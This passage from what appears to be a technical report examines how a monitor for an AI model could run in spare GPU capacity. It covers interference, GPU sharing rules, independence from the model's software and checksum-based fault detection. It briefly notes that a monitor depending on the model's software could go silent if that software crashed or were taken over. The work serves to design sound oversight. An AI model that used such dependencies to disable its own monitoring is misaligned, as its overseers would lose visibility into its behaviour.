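Software that uses the short gaps has to know about them in advance. Balmau and colleagues predict each wait from where the model sends its tokens, with a median error of 8.9 microseconds. Hu and colleagues' scheduler, Hummingbird, detects the calls that usually come just before a gap, then launches background work in pieces that take 77 microseconds on average. The pieces have to be short because users normally can't interrupt a kernel on an NVIDIA GPU after launching it, so a long one would delay the model.

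This advance knowledge comes from the software that runs the model, so relying on it is a problem for the independence condition. If that software crashes or an attacker takes it over, it may stop reporting gaps, and a monitor that runs only in gaps would then stop too. A monitor that waits for NVML depends less on the model's software, but it can't use the short gaps.

### Other uses for the spare capacity

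The main objection is that other work can also use this capacity. Operators have a strong incentive to fill it with work that earns money, and they became better at doing so in 2025 and 2026.

The simplest way to use the idle arithmetic capacity is to serve more requests in each batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that batching policy alone changed the GPU cost per token by a factor of 126.7 on the same model and hardware. All the requests in that test arrived together, unlike requests from live users, so a real service would probably gain less. But larger batches don't always use all the arithmetic capacity. In *SLIM*, some of the larger batches ran out of memory for the key-value cache, and the matrix circuits were still well below their peak at 256 requests.

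Speculative decoding competes more directly for the arithmetic units. A small model, or another method that takes little compute, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The accelerator reads the large model's weights once for several tokens, so checking takes more arithmetic but little extra memory traffic.

Speculative decoding helps less as the batch grows. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a speedup of 1.73 times for a single request and 1.21 times for a batch of 128, using an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested AI agents that write code. The best method was over 2.5 times faster for a single request, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding when batches could exceed 32. *JS²* (2026) found that at high enough loads, speculative decoding can slow decoding down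 even when it guesses only one token ahead.

An operator with heavy traffic might therefore turn speculative decoding off, but that wouldn't necessarily leave room for a large monitor, because extra arithmetic already slows the accelerator down. A small monitor is more likely to fit, since a simple probe adds almost no arithmetic, while checking three guessed tokens roughly quadruples the large model's arithmetic at each step.

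Background jobs can fill longer gaps. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent runs on 8,054 production GPUs. When live requests pause, the system processes work without a deadline, such as document analysis. It raised the cluster's utilisation by 34.6%, which the company counts as a saving of 2,170 GPUs. It can pause a background job within a millisecond by disabling the job's access to the GPU through the driver's control commands.

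Valve restarts background work only after the GPU has been idle for twice the longest gap between decode steps, so that it interrupts each live request at most once. This leaves the short gaps free. Balmau and colleagues' system uses shorter waits for fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt a model. In one test, it did useful work during 36% of the waiting time between chips and had no suitable work ready for about half of that time. Even efficient systems that compete for idle cycles therefore leave some for a monitor, though in the gaps that are hardest to use.

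Chip designers are also trying to reduce idle time. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the TPU 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor, so that its cores spend less time waiting for the key-value cache. A new circuit for combining results across cores cuts the delay of that step by a factor of five. A monitor designed to use the idle time of one chip generation might have less of it available in the next.

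### Reserving capacity for the monitor

An operator who values the monitor enough can reserve part of each accelerator for it instead of relying on idle cycles. *Inference for Reasoning Models* assumes a price of \$4 per hour for an NVIDIA H100 GPU. At that price, reserving 1% of a GPU costs 4 cents an hour, or about \$350 a year. For 10,000 GPUs, it costs about \$3.5 million a year, out of a total of \$350 million.

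A simple probe would need far less than 1% of the arithmetic. A probe that reads 8,000 activations per token performs about one multiplication for every 9 million performed by a model with 70 billion weights. Larger monitors need more, and an operator could decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Memory may cost more than arithmetic. In tests by Balmau and colleagues, keeping a separate fine-tuning program on the GPU took 4.3 to 5.8 gibibytes from the key-value cache, or 5% to 7% of the GPU's memory. If the whole GPU costs \$4 an hour, a proportional charge would be 20 to 28 cents an hour. Much of that memory was for training, so a monitor wouldn't need it. A competing system that trained inside the serving program took only 1.5 to 2.4 gibibytes, partly because it could share that program's working memory. A monitor could save memory in the same way, but it would then depend on the program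 it is supposed to watch.

Reserving capacity for the monitor takes it from the accelerator's main work, but the monitor can then run at peak load, when idle cycles are scarcest. The 6600's peripheral processors similarly had guaranteed access to memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can enforce a reservation by dividing a chip into fixed parts. Hu and colleagues note that this prevents interference between the parts but can't adjust them as the work changes. The monitor's part would therefore be idle whenever the monitor had nothing to check.

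## How a second program slows the first

A monitor can slow the main computation whether it runs in idle cycles or in a reserved part of the chip. The size of this slowdown is called interference. If the main computation takes time $T_0$ alone and $T_1$ with the monitor running, the interference is

$$\frac{T_1}{T_0} - 1$$

A decode step that takes 42 milliseconds instead of 40 therefore has an interference of 5%.

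A second program can greatly slow a task's slowest runs without changing its median time, so checking only the median can miss the interference. *Green-context SM provisioning vs the primary context*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a chain of small, urgent tasks that shared a GPU with a burst of batch work. The chain's median time didn't change, but its 95th percentile rose from 0.59 to 2.97 milliseconds, an interference of about 400%. The slowest run took 5.25 milliseconds.

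The measured slowdown also depends on the choice of $T_0$. *PairSight* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a program's shared running time with its time alone on the same part of the chip. This isolates the effect of competition but leaves out the time the program lost by giving up the rest of the chip. An operator who adds a monitor loses time in both ways, so $T_0$ should be the program's time with the whole chip and no monitor.

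### What two programs share

NVIDIA calls the semi-independent blocks of its GPUs streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Two programs on the same SM compete for its registers, its small cache and the schedulers that start its instructions. Programs on separate SMs avoid this, but they still share a larger cache and the connection to memory. They may also share a launch queue, through which the host submits work. NVIDIA's *Green Contexts* warns that independent tasks in one queue may run one after the other even when SMs are free.

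Most of the interference between programs on separate SMs comes from the shared cache and memory. Liu, Fu and colleagues approximate a program's running time as

$$T \approx T_{\text{compute}} + N(L + Q)$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests to the shared cache and memory, $L$ is the normal delay per request and $Q$ is the extra queueing delay the other program causes. A program with a large $N$ slows down even if $Q$ is small, unless it has other work to do while it waits.

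A monitor doing arithmetic can slow down a model even when the model is mostly waiting for memory. When Liu, Fu and colleagues ran pairs of operations on an NVIDIA A100, memory-heavy operations slowed down markedly even when paired with arithmetic-heavy ones, in some pairings by more than a factor of two. The arithmetic-heavy operations hardly slowed down in any pairing. Decode is memory-heavy, so it is both the phase with the most idle arithmetic capacity and the easiest to slow down.

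The slowdown depends on which operation the second program runs. In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) timed matrix-vector multiplication, the main operation when a model decodes a single request. It took between 2% and 115% longer when various other operations ran alongside it on separate SMs.

Nourai and Bastani (2026), in *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, separately measured the slowdown from sharing each resource. Their main computation imitated one GPU's part in decoding with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights. The computation ran on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, which has 188 SMs.

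| What the second program did | Slowdown of the model |
|---|---|
| Held 60 GB of memory without using it | none measurable |
| Copied up to 13 GB per second to or from the host | about 0% |
| Copied 90 GB per second to or from the host | 21% |
| Exchanged 13 GB per second with another GPU | 2.7% |
| Exchanged 51 GB per second with another GPU | 18% |
| Moved 280–365 GB per second through memory, evenly spaced | 2–7% |
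| Moved 400 GB per second through memory, in millisecond bursts | 38% |

Using memory capacity caused no slowdown here only because the test had memory to spare. The slowdowns from using different resources also don't simply add up. Memory traffic of 100 GB per second slowed the first program by 4% on its own, but by 14% when combined with the two 13 GB per second copies, about twice the sum of the separate slowdowns.

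A monitor can copy activations to the host at the rates in this table that cause little or no slowdown. With 8,000 activations of two bytes each, one layer produces 16 kilobytes per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 0.16 GB per second. Copying all 80 layers of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3 would take 12.8 GB per second, which is close to the highest rate that caused no slowdown. The copies should also be evenly spaced, because bursts slow the first program much more.

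Another of Nourai and Bastani's tests shows that using idle arithmetic circuits barely slows a program unless the extra work has to fetch much data. They ran a toy program that kept the memory connection fully busy and added extra arithmetic on the same SMs. When the extra work used only numbers already in registers, it reached about 95% of the matrix circuits' peak speed and slowed the memory traffic by at most 5%. When it had to fetch data, the slowdown was 1% for a small amount and 30% for four times as much. A monitor always needs some data, so it slows the model least when it reads activations that are still in registers or cache.

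### Power and heat

Even a monitor that used only idle arithmetic circuits and fetched nothing could slow the model, because its arithmetic uses power and the whole chip has one power limit. If the chip is already at that limit, it lowers its clock speed to stay within it, and the model's instructions run more slowly.

The power used by switching circuits is roughly proportional to $fV^2$, where $f$ is the clock frequency and $V$ the voltage. Suppose the monitor adds 2% to the power of a chip already at its power limit. If the voltage stays the same, the clock has to slow by about 2%. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the frequency, the clock has to slow by only about 0.7%. A computation limited by arithmetic would slow by about the same amount as the clock, while a memory-bound one would probably slow less.

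The GPU did not reach its power limit in Nourai and Bastani's decode tests, where it drew 424 of a permitted 600 watts with extra work running. Decode tends to leave power to spare because so many circuits are idle, so the limit is more likely to matter during training and prefill. Even the idle time in training bubbles may not be free of this problem, since a monitor that fills them removes pauses in which the chip would have cooled.

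A monitor that runs as a separate program may use extra power before it does any work. A GPU keeps a context for each program, which holds the program's memory addresses and other state. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) traced the fast clocks of loaded but idle GPUs to this context. It added 26 to 67 watts per GPU, and the overhead grew with the number of contexts. A second context probably adds less if the model already keeps the GPU's clock fast, but a monitor inside the model's own program doesn't need one.

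### Late chips

Many chips training one model usually have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so the slowest chip sets the pace. If each of $n$ chips independently has a probability $p$ of being late, the probability that the step is late is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a monitor independently delays each of 10,000 chips in 0.1% of steps, at least one chip will be late in about 99.995% of steps, so the monitor would delay practically every step of the training run. For 99% of steps to finish on time, each chip could be late only about once in a million steps.

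The slowdown depends on the length of the delay. Adding one millisecond to every ten-second step slows the program by only 0.01%. The delays may also not be independent. If the monitor delayed every chip at the same moment, only 0.1% of steps would be late. Operators should therefore probably run the monitors at the same time, although staggering them would spread the network load more evenly.

Serving a model on many chips has the same problem. Nourai and Bastani used their single-GPU measurements to project the delay for 64 GPUs that wait for one another. They set a limit of 6% on the slowdown of the slowest 1% of steps. In one configuration, a single GPU stayed within this limit at 5.5%, but the projection for 64 GPUs exceeded it at 6.6%. In a worse configuration, a median slowdown of 11.8% grew to a projected 27%.

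Delaying a chip that would have been waiting anyway does no harm. When Balmau and colleagues let fine-tuning run on every GPU of a busy mixture-of-experts service, the 90th-percentile time to the first token rose to 5.03 times its normal value. Restricting when fine-tuning could run reduced this to 1.03 times. The full scheduler also kept new fine-tuning work off the busiest GPU in each layer and started none in the last 60 microseconds of each predicted wait, which reduced the figure to 1.01 times.

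The protection cut the fine-tuning speed by about half, from 2.11 to 1.00 samples per second. A monitor could follow a similar rule if its work can wait until another GPU is the busiest, but if it has to check every layer immediately, it can't avoid running on the busiest GPU.

### Rules for sharing a GPU

Operators can choose between several sharing rules, and those that protect speed well don't always protect against crashes.

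| Rule | Effect on speed | Can one program's crash stop the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Urgent work normally starts first if both programs are waiting | Yes, if they share a context |
| Preemption | Background work stops while it is running | Yes, if they share a context |
| Time slicing | Each program gets the GPU in turn | Usually not |
| MPS (Multi-Process Service) | Programs run together, with an optional cap on each | Usually yes |
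| Green contexts | Each task stays on its assigned SMs | Probably, within one program |
| MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) | Each program has its own SMs, cache and memory | Only if the whole GPU fails |

Strict priority worked for the CDC 6600's memory because each request took one short slot. A GPU kernel can run for milliseconds, and even urgent work has to wait for it. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* calls priority levels "only a performance hint". In Nourai and Bastani's tests, low-priority work in one-millisecond pieces slowed urgent work by up to ten times.

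Pieces of 20 microseconds or less slowed the model by roughly 6% to 10%, while 50-microsecond pieces slowed it by 47% and 200-microsecond pieces by 165%. All these pieces did only arithmetic on registers, so a real monitor would need to use even shorter ones or run on fewer SMs.

Preemption would solve this, but neither NVIDIA nor AMD lets ordinary programs pause GPU work within microseconds, so a background program has to stop between pieces of work. *LOCAL* (2026) measured the delay on a single GPU that served an AI agent. With the agent alone, the 95th-percentile wait was 1.8 milliseconds. A judge model on the same GPU raised it to 1.42 seconds, and background training raised it further to 4.14 seconds. Making the training interruptible cut the wait to 2.68 seconds but reduced training speed by 21.6%.

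The judge's effect is the more worrying result for this proposal, because a second language model that assesses the first one's work is a common kind of monitor. Even before any training was added, the judge made some requests wait more than a second.

By default, separate programs share a GPU through time slicing. According to Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, the GPU alternates between their contexts and never runs kernels from both at once. A monitor can therefore run when the model has no work, but not during memory stalls inside the model's kernels. Both programs should also fit in memory together. Xu and colleagues estimate that two 24-gigabyte models taking turns on a 32-gigabyte GPU would run 4 to 12 times slower, because the GPU would have to move their weights in and out for every token.

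MPS puts the programs into one shared context so that their kernels can run at the same time. The operator can cap a program's share of the GPU, but a cap doesn't reserve anything for the others. Sharing a context also means that a fault in one program can stop the others. Liu, Cui and colleagues deliberately caused faults in one program and found that seven of nine kinds of memory fault, and all five kinds of execution fault, did this.

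A monitor that reads past the end of an array could therefore crash the model. A crash in the model could also stop the monitor just when its record is most needed, which is just as bad for the independence condition. Liu, Cui and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source driver module to contain the memory faults. They also kept standby programs ready, which restored full speed 355 milliseconds after an execution fault. NVIDIA's driver release 610 also stops faults from spreading between programs under MPS if each program has a fixed set of SMs.

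A green context confines a task to particular SMs, but other tasks can still use those SMs unless they are confined too. In the forum post, the GPU had 36 SMs, and the urgent tasks had a green context with eight of them. The batch work had no green context and ran on all 36, which caused the slow cases. When the programmer confined it to the other 28, it barely affected the urgent tasks. The tasks still share cache and memory, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that work in different green contexts will run at the same time.

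MIG's fixed parts give the strongest separation. A GPU can have at most seven of them, and the operator has to clear the running jobs before resizing the parts. The parts still share the board's power supply. Since each has its own memory, a monitor in one can't read activations in another, so the model's software would have to send them. An older NVIDIA technical brief also lists no support on the A100 for using MIG with NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. That would rule out MIG for many models that run on several chips.

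### Experiments with a second job

Nourai and Bastani's main experiment used green contexts to give 140 SMs to the model and the rest to background work. Synthetic arithmetic that kept its data in the cache achieved 23% of its whole-GPU throughput and slowed the median decode step by 5.1%. In the best configuration that stayed within the budget, a real matrix-multiplication job achieved only about 9% of its whole-GPU throughput and slowed the median step by 4.7%.

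The results for small amounts of work are more relevant to a monitor. With 16 SMs, the synthetic work achieved 6% of a GPU and slowed the model by 0.3%, within the measurement noise. The real job also achieved about 6%, on 12 SMs, but slowed the model by 4.4%. Nourai and Bastani attribute most of the difference to the real job's traffic through the shared cache. A simple probe reads little data, so it should be closer to the synthetic case, but they did not test one.

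They also built a single program that stays on the GPU and runs the whole 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3.1 model, with background arithmetic inside it. The background arithmetic got the equivalent of 22% of a GPU while slowing the model by 0.3% for one request, and 24% while slowing it by 1.6% for 16 requests. These figures are an upper limit, because the arithmetic used only registers and produced nothing useful. They still suggest that a monitor built into the model's program can slow the model much less than one running beside it, though the built-in monitor would be less independent.

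Strati and colleagues ran pairs of inference jobs on an NVIDIA H100. When two jobs shared the GPU freely, the 99th-percentile time of several urgent jobs rose more than tenfold. When each job had its own streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the slowdown ranged from 1.1 to 7 times. Their scheduler predicts how much each background kernel will delay the urgent job and launches the kernel only if the total predicted delay stays within a chosen limit. With limits of 10%, 25% and 60%, at most 1.0% of requests took too long, except in one case where 1.2% did.

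Under the 10% limit, the background job often ran so slowly that sharing saved little or no money. The slow speed matters less for a monitor, which needs little computing time. The scheduler also has to profile both programs in advance, which should be easier for a fixed monitor than for whatever jobs customers submit.

Balmau and colleagues tested 63 combinations of model, prompt length and load on four A100s. In 50 of them, the 90th percentiles of both the time to the first token and the time per later token stayed within 10% of normal. The median increases were 4% and 6%. An operator might accept this slowdown to run fine-tuning that would otherwise need more GPUs. It would not be worth accepting for a small monitor, because reserving 1% of each GPU would probably slow the model less.

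*PipeFill* (Arfeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ran unrelated jobs in the pipeline bubbles of a training job. This slowed the main job by less than 2% and, partly in simulation, raised GPU utilisation by up to 63% for a training run on 8,000 GPUs. That run would take 26 days, so a 2% delay would add about half a day and, at \$4 per GPU-hour, cost about \$400,000. The extra jobs would do far more work than the delay loses, but a monitor would have to justify the expense through what it catches.

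Some monitoring has almost no effect. The software that Lei and colleagues ran on their university cluster used less than 0.05% of the host's processor time. It read counters that the hardware already kept and never accessed the model's data.

### Changes to the model's outputs

A monitor could affect the model's output without changing its speed. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218.

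Each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products. The software splits these sums into pieces, and it may split them differently when the batch size or the number of available SMs changes. A monitor can therefore change the rounding by taking some SMs, or by delaying a step by a millisecond if another request arrives in that time and joins the batch.

These rounding differences are tiny, and the model usually chooses the same token. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. In training, the differences accumulate, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

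The altered answers shouldn't be worse on average, and many serving systems vary in this way without a monitor. But the variation makes it harder to show that a monitor is harmless. It also means that an investigator who reruns a logged request may get a different answer.

Nourai and Bastani's LLaMA program produced identical tokens with the background arithmetic on and off. That arithmetic never read or wrote the model's data. A monitor that only reads activations should also leave the tokens unchanged if the batches, the SMs and the model's kernels stay the same. Adding checks inside the kernels is riskier, because the compiler may rearrange the model's own arithmetic around them.

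### Requirements that an operator can test

An operator can turn these problems into five requirements and test them before relying on a monitor.

1. **Lowest priority.** Give the monitor far more work than it would normally have and time the model. The slowdown should hardly change. If the monitor needs a guaranteed minimum share, as the 6600's peripheral processors did, the slowdown from that share counts as interference too.
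2. **No use of the scarcest resource.** This is usually memory bandwidth or capacity during decode, and arithmetic or power during prefill and training. Hardware counters can show the extra memory traffic, and a drop in clock speed reveals a power problem.
3. **A stated bound on delay.** The bound should cover the slowest steps as well as the median. For example, the monitor might be allowed to make a chip more than 1% late only once in a million steps. If there are no late cases in three million independent trials, the true rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. A cluster of 10,000 chips produces that many trials in 300 steps, though delays that affect many chips at once would require a longer test.
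4. **Unchanged outputs.** Run the same requests in the same batches with the monitor on and off, and compare the results bit by bit. The operator first has to run the model twice without the monitor, to find out whether it gives identical results at all.
5. **Separate failures.** Stop the monitor abruptly, then make it read an invalid memory address, while the model is serving requests. The model should continue both times. Crashing the model should likewise leave the monitor running, with its record intact.

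## Fault checks that use spare arithmetic

The closest existing thing to a watchdog that runs in idle cycles is a check for faulty hardware. Such hardware can cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result that raises no error signal. For example, a GPU with one damaged circuit may return a plausible but wrong number, which the program then uses. Data-centre memory generally has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a changed bit, but arithmetic circuits rarely have an equivalent.

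Such faults are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in a large cluster. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta counted six job interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's cases made up 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The true number was probably higher, because nobody has a reason to investigate a fault that causes no visible trouble. The damage can still be serious because chips that train a model together combine their results, so one corrupted value can end up in every copy of the weights.

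### The checksum test

A checksum test is a cheap second calculation whose result must match the main one if the arithmetic was right. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published the version for matrix multiplication in 1984, and the literature calls it algorithm-based fault tolerance, or ABFT. Take two small matrices and their product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

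The test has four steps:

1. Add up each column of $A$, which gives 4 and 6.
2. Add up each row of $B$, which gives 11 and 15.
3. Multiply the sums in pairs and add the products: $4 \times 11 + 6 \times 15 = 134$.
4. Add up all the entries of $AB$: $19 + 22 + 43 + 50 = 134$.

The totals agree because both contain the same products, grouped differently. If a faulty circuit turns the 43 into 47, the fourth step gives 138 and the test fails.

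Separate totals for each row and column also locate the error. The second row of $AB$ should add up to $3 \times 11 + 4 \times 15 = 93$, but now adds up to 97. The first column should add up to $4 \times 5 + 6 \times 7 = 62$, but now adds up to 66. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and first column, and it is too large by 4.

Errors that cancel out can pass the simple test. If the 43 becomes 47 and the 50 becomes 46, the total is still 134. The test also can't detect an input that was wrong before the two calculations began, because both then produce the same wrong answer.

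For two $n \times n$ matrices, the multiplication takes about $2n^3$ operations and the test about $3n^2$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the test needs roughly 1/2,700 as much arithmetic as the multiplication. But if the test runs as a separate program after the multiplication, it has to read the matrices from memory again, which on a memory-bound layer can take far more time than the additions.

### More arithmetic to avoid memory traffic

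A GPU divides a large multiplication among thousands of threads, each of which computes a small block of the result. Kosaian and Rashmi had every thread check its own block while the necessary numbers were in its registers, to avoid extra reads from memory.

The check deliberately does redundant arithmetic. Many threads calculate the same sums, and each thread recalculates the sums of the weights, although the weights never change and the program could have stored their sums in advance. Loading stored sums would add memory traffic, whereas recalculating them uses circuits that would otherwise be idle.

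Kosaian and Rashmi first tried a simpler method, in which each thread did its multiplication twice. Storing both sets of results took twice as many registers, so fewer threads could run at once and the program slowed down a lot. Adding all the repeated results into a few shared registers solved that problem, but the extra multiplications still took too long on larger matrices.

How much a check slows the GPU also depends on which circuits it uses. GPUs do most of a layer's arithmetic on special matrix circuits, while ordinary arithmetic units add up checksums, count loops and calculate memory addresses. On a memory-bound layer, the matrix circuits are mostly idle, but the ordinary units may be busy. For a thread with an 8-by-8 block, full repetition takes 32 extra matrix operations per step. The standard checksum takes only one, but needs many ordinary additions. Kosaian and Rashmi chose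 a version that sums only the weights and multiplies all of the thread's activations by those sums. It takes four extra matrix operations per step and fewer ordinary additions than the standard checksum.

Layers limited by arithmetic leave little idle capacity, and one checksum for the whole matrix is faster there than checks that rely on that capacity. Software for intensity-guided checking therefore times both methods on each layer before a network goes into service and keeps the faster one. The technique is named for a layer's arithmetic intensity, which usually predicts which method is faster.

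The tests used an NVIDIA T4, an inference GPU whose compute and memory bandwidth are balanced at 203 operations per byte. For square matrices below that intensity, whole-matrix checks had up to 6.5 times the overhead of checks inside the threads. Above it, the checks inside the threads had up to 14 times the overhead of whole-matrix checks. Across 14 image and recommendation networks, choosing the type of check for each layer cut overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with using whole-matrix checks for every layer. Overhead fell from 17% to 4.6% for Coral, a small video-filtering network, and from 5.3% to 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50, a much larger image network.

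These experiments measured running time, not how many real faults the checks caught. The design assumes at most one wrong value per layer and relies on other protection for the memory and control circuits. None of the networks was a language model, though decode in language models is memory-bound and should leave similar idle cycles.

### Rounding errors and false alarms

The small whole numbers in the worked example avoided rounding errors. Language models mostly use low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits and rounds 1,001 to 1,000. The two sides of a checksum test are rounded at different points, so they differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The test therefore needs a threshold, and it misses any fault that causes a smaller difference.

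Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, explains why the usual threshold fails at low precision. For sums of $K$ products in a format with relative rounding error $u$, the theory behind it requires

$$Ku \le 0.01$$

With $K = 4{,}096$, the left side is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, so the theory gives no usable limit for bfloat16.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested checksums on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of faults. As Khosla recounts, the bfloat16 version raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they ran the test in 32-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit test still missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines. Ma and colleagues thought the errors were too small, relative to the size of the matrices, to distinguish from rounding error.

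Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications on a healthy T4 and used the measurements, rather than theory, to set a bfloat16 threshold that correct results should exceed about once per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the output.

| Flipped bit | Effect on the number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | multiplies or divides it by at least 65,536 | 166 of 200 |
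| Lower half of the exponent | multiplies or divides it by 2 to 256 | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | reverses its sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper digits | changes it by roughly 3% to 49% | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest digits | changes it by roughly 0.4% to 3% | 0 of 200 |

The test caught 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. Some huge relative changes escaped because dividing a number by 65,536 brings it close to zero, which hardly changes the total if the number was already small. Flipping four of the lowest digits instead of one made no difference.

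Even one false alarm per million checks is too many for a large cluster. A GPU doing 1,000 multiplications of this size per second performs about 137 trillion operations per second, which is realistic for a modern accelerator. If 10,000 such GPUs checked every multiplication, they would raise about ten false alarms per second. A training run can't stop for each one, so a practical system needs a way to identify the real alarms with little extra computation.

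### Confirming suspicions in pipeline bubbles

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, solved this with AEGIS, a system that splits the work in two. A quick check runs alongside the training calculations. When it finds something suspicious, it saves a small amount of data and queues a verification task. The GPU runs these tasks when it would otherwise be waiting, for example in pipeline bubbles. AEGIS runs on ByteDance's training jobs, some of them on about 10,000 GPUs.

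For matrix multiplication, AEGIS's quick check is a checksum taken before the GPU rounds the result. The GPU's matrix circuits add up products in 32-bit precision and round to bfloat16 only when they store the final result. In tests with artificial errors, this checksum caught nearly all errors as small as its own normal rounding noise. A checksum of the stored results did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

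If the two totals differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS saves the row of activations with the largest difference and the matching row of results. The weights usually stay in memory, so AEGIS doesn't need to save them. The verification task then repeats that part of the multiplication and compares the results bit by bit. The threshold doubles after an alarm and falls again after a quiet period, which limits the length of the queue.

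Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. For each token being processed, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Two matrices in the backward pass must therefore have the same column sums. An error in any of several preceding steps would break this equality, so AEGIS can check all of those steps with two sets of additions.

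Another kind of check needs no threshold, because it uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. On healthy hardware, the two results should match bit for bit. AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the two fingerprints. An error early in a repeated chain of operations carries through to the end, so AEGIS only has to check the last result.

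In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate for Gemini. Only three incidents caused a visible failure in training. Repeated calculations caught twelve incidents, and checksums and related warnings caught six, though AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of operations to save time. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

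The overhead was 0.86%. Tests on up to 1,024 GPUs suggest that applying the checksums to every eligible operation would have raised it to roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. Most of the quick checking happens during the main computation, and AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for unfinished verification, so only part of the system runs in idle time.

At \$4 per GPU-hour, 0.86% of 35 million GPU-hours costs about \$1.2 million, or \$67,000 per incident. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs costs \$40,000 an hour, so the checks pay for themselves if each detection saves an average of about an hour and 40 minutes of training. They probably do, since most of the faults were invisible and could have corrupted a run for days.

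Lei, Zheng and colleagues also ran AEGIS ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight, though no single type of check caught them all. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. The comparison is somewhat biased against the diagnostics, because these machines had already passed similar tests before they entered service. It may also favor AEGIS if AEGIS first exposed some of the machines.

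Other methods, including repeated training runs, found one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed during the deployment. Its errors occurred outside the model's main layers, where AEGIS had no checks. Other faulty GPUs may have gone undetected, so the 18 out of 19 that AEGIS found isn't a reliable detection rate.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues counted false alarms only for an additional warning system that compares checksum differences across GPUs. Of its 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from a single GPU whose suspected fault no diagnostic test could reproduce. At least three of the other four seem to have been false alarms, caused by unusual values early in training.

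Checking has to happen during real work partly because some faults appear only occasionally. One faulty GPU trained the same small model 50 times, and only one run went wrong. Its errors also appeared only when the input numbers were in a certain range. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault came back a month later. A test before training could easily miss faults like these, and a log of past warnings would help engineers recognise a machine with a recurring fault.

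### Running every calculation twice

A more thorough approach is to do every operation twice and compare the results. This covers operations without a convenient checksum rule and avoids rounding thresholds, but it doubles the arithmetic. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead for training. Like AEGIS, it uses the recomputation in the backward pass as the second execution. It postpones other repetitions until the GPU is waiting for data from other chips.

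The software does most of its planning before training. It measures how long each operation takes, how much memory it needs and when the chip will be waiting, then schedules repetitions of the operations during those waits. When it postpones a repetition, it has to keep the original operation's inputs and results in memory until the check is done. If memory runs short, it repeats the quickest operations immediately. In mixture-of-experts models, the waits depend on where the tokens go, so a second planner makes some decisions during training.

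Park and colleagues tested three models on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14%, and its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than a system that repeated every operation immediately. The overhead was low partly because calculation took up a small share of the time in these tests. In the Mistral-Large model, it took about 32% of each training step, and communication and other waits took nearly all the rest, so even immediate repetition would have lengthened a step by only about 32%. A better-optimised cluster would have shorter waits, so SpareTrain would probably slow it down more.

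Detection is complete if the two executions never make the same mistake, but this claim rests on the design rather than a measured detection rate. Papernotes' *SpareTrain*, a third-party summary of the paper, lists as a weakness the lack of a full reliability test with injected faults. It also notes that SpareTrain leaves pipeline bubbles unused because they are too irregular, although AEGIS uses them for its much smaller tasks. An operator who wants one percent overhead would choose AEGIS and accept that it covers fewer operations.

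### Cheaper checks for selected operations

If some errors do more harm than others, a monitor can save time by concentrating on the more harmful ones. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at different points in two small language models during training. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large disturbance that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token gets, caused only a small disturbance at first but left the largest lasting change. A monitor that looks for sudden jumps in the model's error rate would probably miss these more harmful errors.

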